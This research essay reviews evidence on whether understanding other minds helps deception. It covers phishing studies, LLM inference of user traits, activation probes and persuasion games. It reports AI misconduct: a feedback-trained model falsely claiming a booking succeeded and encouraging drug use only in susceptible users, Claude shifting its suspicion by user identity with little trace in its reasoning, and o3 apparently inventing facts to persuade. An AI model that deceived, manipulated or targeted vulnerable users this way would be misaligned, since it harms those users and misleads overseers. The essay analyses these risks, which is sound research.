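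Children who understand minds better are not always more dishonest. O'Connor and Evans found that preschoolers who scored higher on theory-of-mind tests were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors Involved in Primary School-age Children's Cheating and Lying Behavior*, which describes this result, also cites evidence that more advanced forms of theory of mind help children keep their story straight after lying. A fraudster needs the same ability to maintain a pretext when the target asks questions.

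The training experiments concern children who went from not lying to lying, a change adult fraudsters made long ago. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review, argues that all dishonest behaviour requires theory of mind. If so, theory of mind may be a minimum requirement that nearly every adult meets. Evidence that a three-year-old needs some understanding of other minds to lie doesn't show that an adult with an unusually good understanding of them will defraud more people than an average one.

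### What an attacker gains from facts about the target

In April 2005, researchers sent students at Indiana University a harmless imitation of a phishing email. The message appeared to come from a friend for most of the students, and the researchers had identified these friends from public social-network data. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The attack counted as successful only if the student followed the link and entered a valid university username and password. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) report in *Social Phishing* that it succeeded with 349 of 487 students in the friend group (72%, 95% CI 68–76%) and 15 of 94 in the control group (16%, 95% CI 9–23%).

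The exact figures may not apply to other people. The researchers chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than typical students. But the comparison is unusually well controlled, since only the apparent sender changed.

The attack required very little perspective-taking. The researchers had to know that people trust their friends and to identify one friend of each target, but they did not need to know what any target feared or wanted. Men fell for a message from a woman 68% of the time and from a man 53% of the time, so choosing the right friend helped somewhat. But because of a programming error in another part of the experiment, 260 students received a nonsensical email that was addressed to somebody else and supposedly sent by the students themselves. It still deceived 53% of them.

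An attacker can sometimes do well without knowing anyone's friends, just by knowing what students in general are like. *Spear Phishing Attacks*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017), describes an experiment in which Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 university students a message from a made-up person with a link to supposed party pictures. The share who clicked was 20% by email and 42.5% on Facebook. These figures aren't comparable with those from Indiana, because clicking a link is a much smaller mistake than giving away a password. The most common reason students gave for clicking was curiosity (34%), followed by the message fitting what they expected (27%), and 16% thought they might know the sender.

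Xu, Singh and Rajivan (2023), in *Personalized persuasion*, varied how much attackers knew about their targets. They built a simulation called SpearSim and recruited 28 groups of four students. In each group, three students played office workers dealing with their email, unaware that the fourth was writing fraudulent messages to them. Half of the attackers had only basic facts, such as name, location, birth date and education. The other half also had details of the targets' families, jobs and colleagues. Each attacker sent nine messages, for a total of 252.

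Recipients suspected 44% of the messages from attackers who had basic facts, but only 19% of those from attackers who had more information. Xu and colleagues say that the extra information made people 2.97 times more vulnerable, but 2.97 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), which is larger than the ratio of the success rates. If every message that aroused no suspicion succeeded, the success rate rose from 56% to 81%, which is a big advantage for the attacker but a relative increase of a little under half.

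Adding more personal details doesn't seem to explain it. Xu's dissertation, *Modeling memory processes in phishing decision making* (2023), gives a fuller account of the experiment. Messages that drew on several kinds of facts did no better than those that used only the basic ones, but some combinations appeared in as few as six messages, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Including the target's name made no detectable difference. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) found in *Engineered Persuasion* that details can also backfire when they don't fit the recipient's work.

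The attacker's assumed identity seems to have mattered more. The odds of success were 13 times higher when attackers posed as a friend, and 26 times higher when they posed as a colleague, than when they posed as a company. When the pretext was a problem with a bank account, attackers with only basic facts mostly posed as companies or automated notices, while those with more facts tried a wider range of identities. When the analysis included the choice of identity, the advantage of having more facts fell to an odds ratio of about 2 and was no longer statistically significant. This fits the Indiana result, where the friend's name alone produced the effect. But the attackers chose their own identities, and they posed as friends and colleagues most often with a job-application pretext, which was far more successful than the bank one anyway.

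### Separating information from skill

Xu attributes the SpearSim result to theory of mind, arguing that an attacker with more facts can better imagine the target, predict the target's reaction and invent a believable story. That is plausible, but Xu did not measure anyone's theory of mind, and there are simpler explanations. Even a perceptive attacker can't pose as one of the target's colleagues without knowing who they are. The attackers with more facts also worked harder, making an average of 167 more edits per message, and messages with more edits deceived more people.

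Isolating skill would require giving every attacker the same facts and comparing those who are good at reading others with those who aren't. Neither the Indiana experiment nor SpearSim did this. The closest evidence is Eyal and colleagues' finding that asking people what they think works better than imagining it. Together, these results give more support to the claim that information helps an attacker than to the claim that perspective-taking does.

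In SpearSim, attackers whose first language was English succeeded about 1.8 more times out of nine than the others. This probably reflects fluency, since native English speakers have no obvious advantage in understanding other people's minds.

Very few studies examine working fraudsters directly. Xu notes that researchers have mostly examined the technical traces of phishing, such as the software kits and hijacked domains that criminals use. These traces show how an attack reached its victims but very little about how the attacker thought about them. The SpearSim attackers were students who had just taken a short training course. Xu plans to repeat the experiment with professional social engineers and ethical hackers, who would be more realistic but are still not criminals.

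Victims are not a reliable source either. After the Indiana experiment, the researchers opened a blog for comments and got 440 posts in three days. Several hundred students had fallen for the messages, but nobody who posted admitted it. It is therefore unclear whether successful fraudsters understand their victims unusually well or mostly approach more people.

### What could carry over to a model

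The findings on willingness are the least likely to apply to AI models. Epley and Pierce both explain their results by people's expectation that a rival will take advantage of them, and a language model need not have rivals or fear them. It might still imitate suspicious people, having learned from their writing, so this should be tested. When a criminal uses a model, the criminal already has the motive, and the model's willingness matters only if it refuses to help. Cohen's results also suggest that, if empathy holds some people back from deceiving, a fraudster who leaves the conversation to a model may feel less empathy for the victim and so be less restrained.

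The findings on skill don't depend on fear. Ding and colleagues attribute their result to the ability to reason about false beliefs, and any system with that ability could in principle use it to deceive. But the models that bluffed in price negotiations are already well past the stage of the three-year-olds. The human evidence doesn't settle whether a model that understands its target better will deceive that target more often.

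The benefits of information should carry over to models most easily, because an attacker can give a model the same facts that Xu gave the students. A model would also avoid some of the students' limitations, since they spent nearly seven minutes on each message, put in more effort when they had more material, and did worse if English was not their first language. A model can write fluent, heavily customised messages in seconds, which could make fraud more effective without any improvement in perspective-taking. A model would have added much less to the Indiana attack, where changing the sender's name alone raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

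## What models learn about their users, and what training can make them do with it

In SpearSim, the experimenters gave the students their facts about the targets. A chatbot can get facts about its user in four ways. The user may volunteer them, the system may have stored them from earlier sessions, the company running the system may supply them, or the model may infer them from the style and content of what the user writes.

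People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed complete ChatGPT histories donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. A quarter of these concerned work or education, 19% lifestyle and habits, and 12% mental state, personality or mood. Few people stated their age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%). Almost half of the disclosures came in the second half of the average history.

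Systems usually store information about a user by writing notes or a summary after one session and adding them to the text the model receives in the next. Operators can add information the same way. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives the model the email address of the user's account. When they also supplied a name and profession, Claude recalled specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people they tested. The same details would reveal little else about someone unknown.

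Each source can be wrong in a different way. A user can lie, a stored note about the user's job can be out of date, and the person typing may not be the account's owner. Errors in inference are the least obvious, because a guess based on a stereotype can look just like one based on evidence.

### Guessing who wrote a text

The best-known test of inference, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess up to eight personal attributes. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%). Slight clues can be enough. In one illustration, a commuter complains about waiting at an intersection for a hook turn, and GPT-4 works out that the writer lives in Melbourne,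 where drivers make this manoeuvre. After a commercial anonymisation tool removed direct references to places, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

However, the researchers could not ask the Reddit users for the right answers, so they read the comments themselves and kept only the labels they were at least quite certain of. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about details those readers could infer from the comments. The savings may matter more to an attacker than the exact accuracy, since using the models took about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that human readers needed.

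Zaman and Garimella could check a model's guesses about users against the users' own answers. They removed messages in which people directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion, then gave the rest to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They scored its guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses members of a group or wrongly places others in it.

| Attribute (1,057 users) | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
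|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age, in four brackets | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The model clearly did better than guessing from population averages alone, which is what premise 2 requires. But it predicted age only slightly better than a conventional classifier did. The country result is also less impressive than it looks, because Brazilians can be recognized by their Portuguese and the filter, as the methods section describes it, did not target place names.

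The model's errors followed stereotypes. In its explanations, it inferred that users were male from technical questions, Western from technical skill, American from fluent English and young from contemporary interests. It correctly identified only half of the women, 53% of the Pakistanis and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An attacker who trusted such a profile might address a 50-year-old engineer in Lahore as a young American man. Newer models would probably score higher, since accuracy in the Reddit test rose from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest, but greater size alone may not remove the stereotypes.

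Models can also guess at people's states of mind. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested this on 240 synthetic conversations. The model's first guess was right for 74.6% of mental-health attributes, compared with 80.4% of demographic and socioeconomic ones. The paper attributes the difference to people hinting and hedging about their mental health, which leaves the model to interpret what they mean. With three guesses, the model recovered 95.3% of the mental-health attributes, but three guesses will often include the right answer when there are only a few possibilities. Real people may also give less useful hints than the synthetic conversations did.

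### Reading and changing the picture inside a model

In these tests, researchers asked the model to write down its guesses, but a model may also infer things about the user without being asked. Researchers look for these inferences in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually use a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a trait such as the user's gender from those numbers.

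In 2024 a research team used probes to build a dashboard for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The dashboard showed the model's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could alter the estimates, and the model's answers changed accordingly.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, extended this approach to 13 attributes. These include the user's emotional state, trust in AI, and whether the user wants the truth or only confirmation. The method has four steps:

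1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer.
2. A mapping *A* compresses the model's activations *h* into a list of 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*, about a thirty-second of their original size.
3. A second copy of the model receives a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A mapping *B* adds the compressed list to this copy's activations, which change from *h′* to *h′* + *Bv*.
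4. Training adjusts *A* and *B*, and nothing else, to make the second copy's probabilities match the first set as closely as possible. (The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.)

The second copy has no other information about this user, so the 128 numbers must contain whatever it needs to reproduce the answers. The researchers can then edit the numbers, for instance by moving them from the average for male users towards the average for female users, and see what changes.

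In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Editing the raw activations flipped 21%, and a random change of the same size flipped 13%. The edits also flipped 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes, so they were not very precise. The advantage over editing raw activations was smaller in the two other models, at 23 and 13 percentage points. The edits also affected ordinary advice. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led the model to recommend cheaper travel.

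The same paper casts doubt on some earlier measurements. Researchers often train probes on staged cues, such as a sentence stating the user's gender before an unrelated request. Probes trained this way on Llama 3.1 scored 0.99 on other staged examples but only 0.43 at recovering the model's picture of the user from natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Holmov and colleagues say the 2024 dashboard relied on staged cues, so its readings may be less reliable in everyday use.

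The method recovers how a model represents the user, but doesn't check whether that representation is accurate. On average, the three models represented the user as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence in most of these traits. A similar default led to errors in Zaman and Garimella's model. An inaccurate representation can still change how a model treats someone. Models can also fail to use accurate information about users. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, represents users' age groups distinctly but does poorly at acknowledging age or acting on it.

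### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

A system that remembers its users might also get them to reveal more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Google DeepMind trial with 992 participants, who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. The control chatbot kept nothing between sessions, the memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the survey chatbot received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

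Participants noticed the personalisation. On a combined measure of how well the chatbot knew them and adapted to them, the memory group scored 0.67 standard deviations above the control group and the survey group 0.79. But the personalisation did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, since closeness rose by about 0.19 standard deviations per session in the control group and at a similar rate in the others. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose with repeated use in all groups.

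The groups did differ in what they disclosed and how they regarded advice. The table gives differences from the control group in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, averaged over the sessions | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Pieces of personal information counted in the conversations | +0.25 (borderline) | no significant difference |
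| Overall disclosure, as people reported it themselves | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Willingness to take the chatbot's advice, at the start | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| Comfort asking a human expert for advice, afterwards | no significant difference | +0.29 |
| Comfort asking a friend for advice, afterwards | no significant difference | +0.25 (borderline) |
| Agreement that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.23 | −0.16 |
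| Plausible suggestions accepted from the AI in a final task | +0.17 | +0.10 (not significant) |

People talking to the memory chatbot revealed an average of 3.34 pieces of personal information per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the control group. The number also grew faster from day to day with memory. Yet these participants did not report having disclosed more. If the effect is real, memory helps a system collect more personal information, and users may not notice. But the effect is small, the overall difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the count was an exploratory measure in a study with many outcomes.

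Personalisation initially made people less willing to take advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon can feel intrusive. This can't fully explain the reluctance of the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. That day, it differed from the control chatbot only in its instructions to personalise, which the researchers acknowledge may have caused the reluctance. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's. According to the trial's estimates, this had closed at least half of the gap by the fifth day, but not all of it.

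After five days, the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people for advice, while the survey group had not. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend.

Nobody in this trial was trying to exploit the participants, and the personalised chatbots had instructions to use only what people had told them and not to speculate. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a system acts on its own inferences, or when it is used to profit from what people reveal.

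### How training can single out susceptible users

Exploitation can arise without an attacker if a developer trains a model on its users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training. In each training round, the model talked with many users played by another model, which also rated its replies. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

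When every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users rated it badly if it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to use drugs, and the model learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

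Real users probably wouldn't all reward harmful encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share who did. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while continuing to advise the other 98% properly.

A calculation with invented ratings shows why being rare does little to protect susceptible users. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while susceptible users rate them 0.4 and 0.9.

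| What the model does | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.792 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 0.802 |

If a model can tell users apart, training pushes it towards the harmful policy of treating them differently, because doing so gets slightly higher ratings. Without that ability, the model would learn to behave well, because encouraging every user would drastically lower its ratings.

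The model recognised susceptible users from a short description at the start of each conversation, which implied either that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. The results held even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so the content of the cue didn't matter much. The model could use any detail that reliably went with the exploitable ratings.

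The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried helped only partly. They mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, but the harmful behaviour fell only slightly. They also had GPT-4o-mini screen out harmful conversations before training. This worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and began manipulating users in another way, nudging them to reconsider the trip by, for instance, questioning the weather at their destination.

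Ordinary tests would also have missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples even improved the scores of models that were still harmful. Any test that averages over typical users has this weakness, because those users never see the behaviour.

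The experiment was limited because its users were simulated, its model was small and is now old, and its descriptions made susceptible users easier to spot than they would be in life. Similar harm did appear in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters when all users were exploitable. The paper also cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. But in such training, models usually have no information about individual evaluators, so that result supports the claim that training creates an incentive to mislead people, but not that models target particular people.

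Later work has examined parts of this mechanism separately. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic advice made real people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. These results support the claim that flattery can harm people, but they don't show a model learning whom to flatter.

Developers are also finding ways to train models on individual users' preferences. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, object that the standard method assumes everyone likes the same things, because it uses a single model of what people like. Their alternative learns to write a summary of each user. This may well make models more helpful, as intended, but the summaries could also provide the kind of cue that Williams and colleagues had to write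 by hand.

Commercial models also appear to treat recognised individuals differently. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 borderline harmful requests under 280 identities. Compared with its responses to members of the public, the model was 7.3 percentage points less likely to show suspicion when the apparent user was Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, and 14 points more likely when it was Emily Bender, a linguist. Average effects for well-known AI researchers were much smaller, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in them. They think it unlikely that companies trained this behaviour in deliberately. Across the main tests of Claude, the model mentioned the user's identity in its visible reasoning in only 0.84% of trials, so someone monitoring that reasoning would rarely have seen why its behaviour changed.

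### Attributes, beliefs and wants

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that models understand their users. From her messages, a model might infer that the woman with the electricity bill is in her thirties and has a low income. But many people who fit that description aren't afraid of losing their electricity this week, and a fraudster would need to know that she is.

The measurements partly support the sceptic. Among 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella's model scored 0.88 on gender and 0.78 on education from ChatGPT histories, but only 0.52 on how people had voted, the lowest of the six attributes. A vote is also a crude summary of someone's political beliefs. Holmov and colleagues do include states of mind, but the model had to choose from short lists, with six options for the user's emotional state. A label such as "stressed" leaves out what the user is afraid of,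 for example that a supplier will cut her off on Friday.

In a conversation, though, a model often doesn't need to infer the fear, because the woman will mention it when she asks for help. This gives a company with access to her chats an advantage over a criminal who has only her public posts. The criminal could try to get similar information with a chatbot that asks questions, which would fit Eyal and colleagues' finding that asking people works much better than imagining their views. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot with hidden instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. The simulated users were instructed not to reveal these, but the chatbot still guessed right 59.2% of the time. That test also covered only attributes, and real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

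Knowing an attribute of a user can be enough to harm them, even if it reveals nothing about their beliefs. The model that Williams and colleagues trained needed only a cue that correlated with the right kind of feedback. Similarly, someone selling a worthless pension product could gain from knowing which users are near retirement, without knowing what they think about pensions.

The objection is much stronger for deception that has to last. *Language Models Model Us* argues that a deceptive system loses the listener's trust as soon as it makes a claim the listener finds unbelievable, so it needs a good model of what the listener believes. Unlike their age, a listener's beliefs can change with every message, partly because of what the deceiver has just told them, and a model that guesses age and gender well may still lose track of those beliefs.

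## Whether models can plan with what they know about a mind

A fraudster who knows exactly what a target believes still has to choose words that will change the target's mind. Most theory-of-mind tests don't test this step. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally's marble is moved while she is out of the room, and the test-taker only has to say where she will look for it. To make Sally look in the wrong place, someone would have to plan ahead, lead her out of the room, move the marble while she is away and keep her from hearing about it.

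The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes literal theory of mind (predicting what others think or will do) from functional theory of mind (adjusting one's own behaviour to those predictions). Planning theory of mind goes a little further, because its aim is to change the other mind.

Small models can fail before they get as far as planning, because they can identify what someone believes without using it to predict what that person will do. Suppose a shopper puts a sealed carton of sour milk in her basket. A model might have to choose whether she knows the milk is sour, and then what she will do next. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) used two-option questions like these. Llama 3.1 8B was right about characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but right about their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing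 would have scored about 50%, so the model was probably predicting behaviour as if the characters knew what the reader knows. When the researchers reminded it of the character's mental state, its score rose to 63.2%. They tested only three fairly small open models, and on other benchmarks the gap was much smaller or even reversed.

### A game in which telling everything fails

Moore and colleagues designed their persuasion game, MindGames, to test planning directly. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, for example on how to govern large language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things (here safety, development speed and public trust), which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five and has its own likes and dislikes. Learning two of the four missing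 facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning the other two would lead it to choose one the persuader doesn't want.

In the paper's example, the persuader wants proposal A and the target starts out preferring proposal C. The target likes safety, speed and trust. It doesn't know that A increases speed, that C reduces safety, or that B increases both speed and trust. In the table, each proposal gains a point for every welcome effect and loses one for every unwelcome effect. The facts the target starts with are assumed to add up to one point for C and none for A or B.

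| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A increases speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, it keeps its first choice) |
| A increases speed and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to make one point for A and one against C, and say nothing about B. Praising A isn't enough, and telling the target everything makes it choose B. The persuader can do this without saying anything false, much as Anna did with Bob.

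A persuader could also win by luck. Suppose it states *n* facts at random, sometimes repeating itself. It wins if it mentions both helpful facts and neither harmful one. The chance of avoiding the harmful facts is (7/9)ⁿ. Given that, the chance of hitting both helpful facts among the remaining seven is 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ. Multiplying the two gives

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ],

which is never more than about 7.5%, at *n* = 6. A persuader who says less will probably miss a helpful fact, and one who says more will probably let slip a harmful one.

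The first experiment used a bot as the target. The bot believed whatever the persuader told it and always chose the proposal with the highest score given what it knew, so rhetoric had no effect on it. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The persuader could see what the target knew and liked in the "shown" games, but had to ask in the "hidden" games.

### The results

Two further experiments replaced the bot with people. In one, they played assigned roles, each with a list of likes and dislikes, and earned a $1 bonus each time they chose the best proposal for their role. In the other, they acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

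| Target | Target's mind | o3 | Human persuaders | Games (o3, human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200 each |
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% | about 200 each |
| Person in an assigned role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 |
| Person in an assigned role | Shown | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 |
| Person with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 |
| Person with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 |

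In the hidden games against the bot, o3 did no better than random disclosure. On average, it told the bot 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions, while people told the bot 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions.

The human persuaders are not a high standard. Seeing the bot's mind did not improve their results, and they still asked an average of 3.4 questions per game when they could already see most of the answers. Some never won in five attempts, while others won every time. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), who first reported these human results in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, suspect that participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions fully.

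Once the targets were people, o3 no longer did worse in the hidden games. It scored higher than the human persuaders in both experiments, though these differences could be due to chance.

### How o3 persuaded people

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades people without planning theory of mind. In the hidden role-playing games, human persuaders asked an average of 1.6 questions and disclosed 1.9 facts, while o3 asked 0.4 questions and disclosed 4.4 facts. It asked more questions (2.2) when it could already see the answers. The researchers suggest that o3 overloads the conversation with information, perhaps because its training rewarded long answers. People tolerated this, but when o3 was persuading a bot, the extra information often led the bot to the wrong proposal.

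The researchers also worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. In the hidden role-playing games, o3 persuaded 51% of the people but would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. So neither o3 nor the human persuaders were succeeding by choosing the right facts. The first experiment had shown that people can choose the right facts, but they apparently don't try to when the target is another person.

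The evidence that o3 asked few questions is solid, but it is less clear that o3 won by saying more. In the games with human targets, persuaders who disclosed more facts were not significantly more likely to win. In the role-playing games, longer messages were associated with fewer wins, and o3 still did better than people after the researchers adjusted for message length and the number of facts disclosed. But o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from whatever else o3 does well.

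The sample conversations suggest other explanations. In one, the target wanted a proposal that gave pupils more choice at lunch, and o3 argued that more choice would lead to waste and unhealthy eating. In another, about ocean energy, o3 told the target that 2% of the project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect each attribute, so o3 seems to have made up this detail. A few examples can't show how often o3 made things up or whether doing so helped. If it helped, o3 won partly by deceiving people, which may require little insight into the particular person.

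People were also easier to persuade because they could do the persuader a favour when two proposals were equally good, whereas the bot stuck to its first choice. In 61% of the role-playing games, people chose what the bot would have chosen. In another 20% they chose something that looked equally good on the information they had, and in 19% they chose something that was actually better for them. They almost never chose worse than the bot, so when persuaders won games against people that they would have lost against the bot, they did not win at the target's expense.

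But this is a lenient test, because the bot would have relied on the same selective information. The average target earned only $0.09 in bonuses, so very few targets can have found the proposal that was best for them. In the worked example, a target who switches from C to A gains one point but misses the two points that B would have given. By the strict definition, the persuader hasn't exploited the target, because the target is better off than before the conversation.

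### Failing to plan or failing to ask

o3's 6% may partly reflect how odd the bot is as a conversation partner. People volunteer what they care about, for example by asking which option would be best for the environment. A model that learned from such cooperative conversations might do badly with a bot that gives only stock replies. The software that decided when the bot should answer also missed 3 of 17 questions when the researchers checked 74 messages from across the experiments. But the human persuaders faced the same bot and won 29% of the time.

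Other simulated targets also distort results. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had GPT-5 try to persuade real people and recorded their beliefs after each message. About half barely changed their beliefs, while the rest shifted substantially early on and then drifted partway back. An ordinary language model playing the target didn't behave like this, and even a naive persuader could move it. A simulation that kept track of several related beliefs was harder to move, and a model judged it more lifelike. Changing the simulated target also changed which models ranked as the best persuaders. A score against any single artificial target, including the rational bot, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would persuade people.

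The 2025 paper gives the best indication of what went wrong against the bot. It tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, which won about 20% of the hidden games. A hint that it might ask about the target's preferences did not improve its results. The model won 60% after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80% when the format made it choose on each turn between asking and telling. It won about as often when it could see the target's mind. Each variant had only 20 games, so the percentages are rough, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

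So o1-preview could use the answers but often failed to ask the questions. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind. That is reasonable, but if one example can largely fix this failure, the failure offers little protection against a person who wants the model to manipulate someone. Models without o1-preview's reasoning training also asked more questions in these variants but won no more often, so they seem to have lacked the ability to plan as well.

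Moore and colleagues acknowledge that limits in multi-step planning or working memory might also explain o3's failure, without any special difficulty in understanding minds. A hidden game takes more steps than a shown game because the persuader has to ask questions, remember the answers and decide when it knows enough.

### How reliable the results with people are

The researchers planned 200 games per condition with human targets, then lowered the goal to 100 because so many participants dropped out. They also excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's assigned or estimated values. This removed half of the completed role-playing games and about 60% of those in the last experiment. It removed 125 of o3's 166 games there, leaving 23 hidden games and 18 shown ones, so o3's 94% represents 17 wins out of 18.

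Some conclusions change when the excluded games are included. In the last experiment, o3's lead over people in the hidden games becomes statistically significant, but the difference between o3's results in hidden and shown games (43% and 94% in the strict analysis) is no longer significant.

That second change matters for premise 4 because it compares the same model with and without knowledge of a real person's values. In the role-playing games, o3's rise from 51% to 66% could also be chance. The game therefore doesn't show that knowing a target's mind made o3 more persuasive with people, although that knowledge clearly helped with the bot.

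The finding that o3 beats people in the shown games is more reliable. In the role-playing experiment, it holds whether or not the excluded games are counted. In the last experiment, it holds when they are counted, but without them it just misses significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051).

### Creating beliefs by controlling what people see

Someone can also plant a belief without arguing for it. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated building. A model could move characters and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change details such as a laptop's charge. It had to use these actions to bring about a list of beliefs in the characters and facts about the building.

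One goal was that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while it is actually in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The solution takes three steps:

1. Bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she can't see it.

Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. The researchers gave 600 tasks to six models and divided the same tasks among 40 people, 15 each.

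GPT-5 passed about 80% of the false-belief tasks, while human participants passed about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 48%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human result, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about a third. The human participants used a drag-and-drop screen and had first passed two simple practice tasks, which excluded those who couldn't follow the basic idea.

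False beliefs were harder to create than true ones for every model and for people. Creating a true belief only requires letting the character see the facts, but creating a false one also requires hiding a later change. Slater and colleagues call this a good sign for alignment, since it suggests that models are better at honest tasks than deceptive ones. The result is least reassuring for the best model, GPT-5, whose success fell only from about 88% on true beliefs to 80% on false ones, compared with a fall from about 89% to 55% for people. The true-belief tasks may also require very little theory of mind. Claude 3 Haiku, a small old model, did about as well on them as people but passed only one of the 440 false-belief tasks.

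Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what. Sonnet 4.5 answered all the questions correctly for 81% of the false-belief tasks, but succeeded in only 48% when it had to act. This is the usual gap between predicting and planning, but GPT-5 did not show it, scoring 77% on the questions and 80% on the actions. In 74 tasks, GPT-5 created the required beliefs despite getting a question about the matching story wrong.

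### Known and unknown minds

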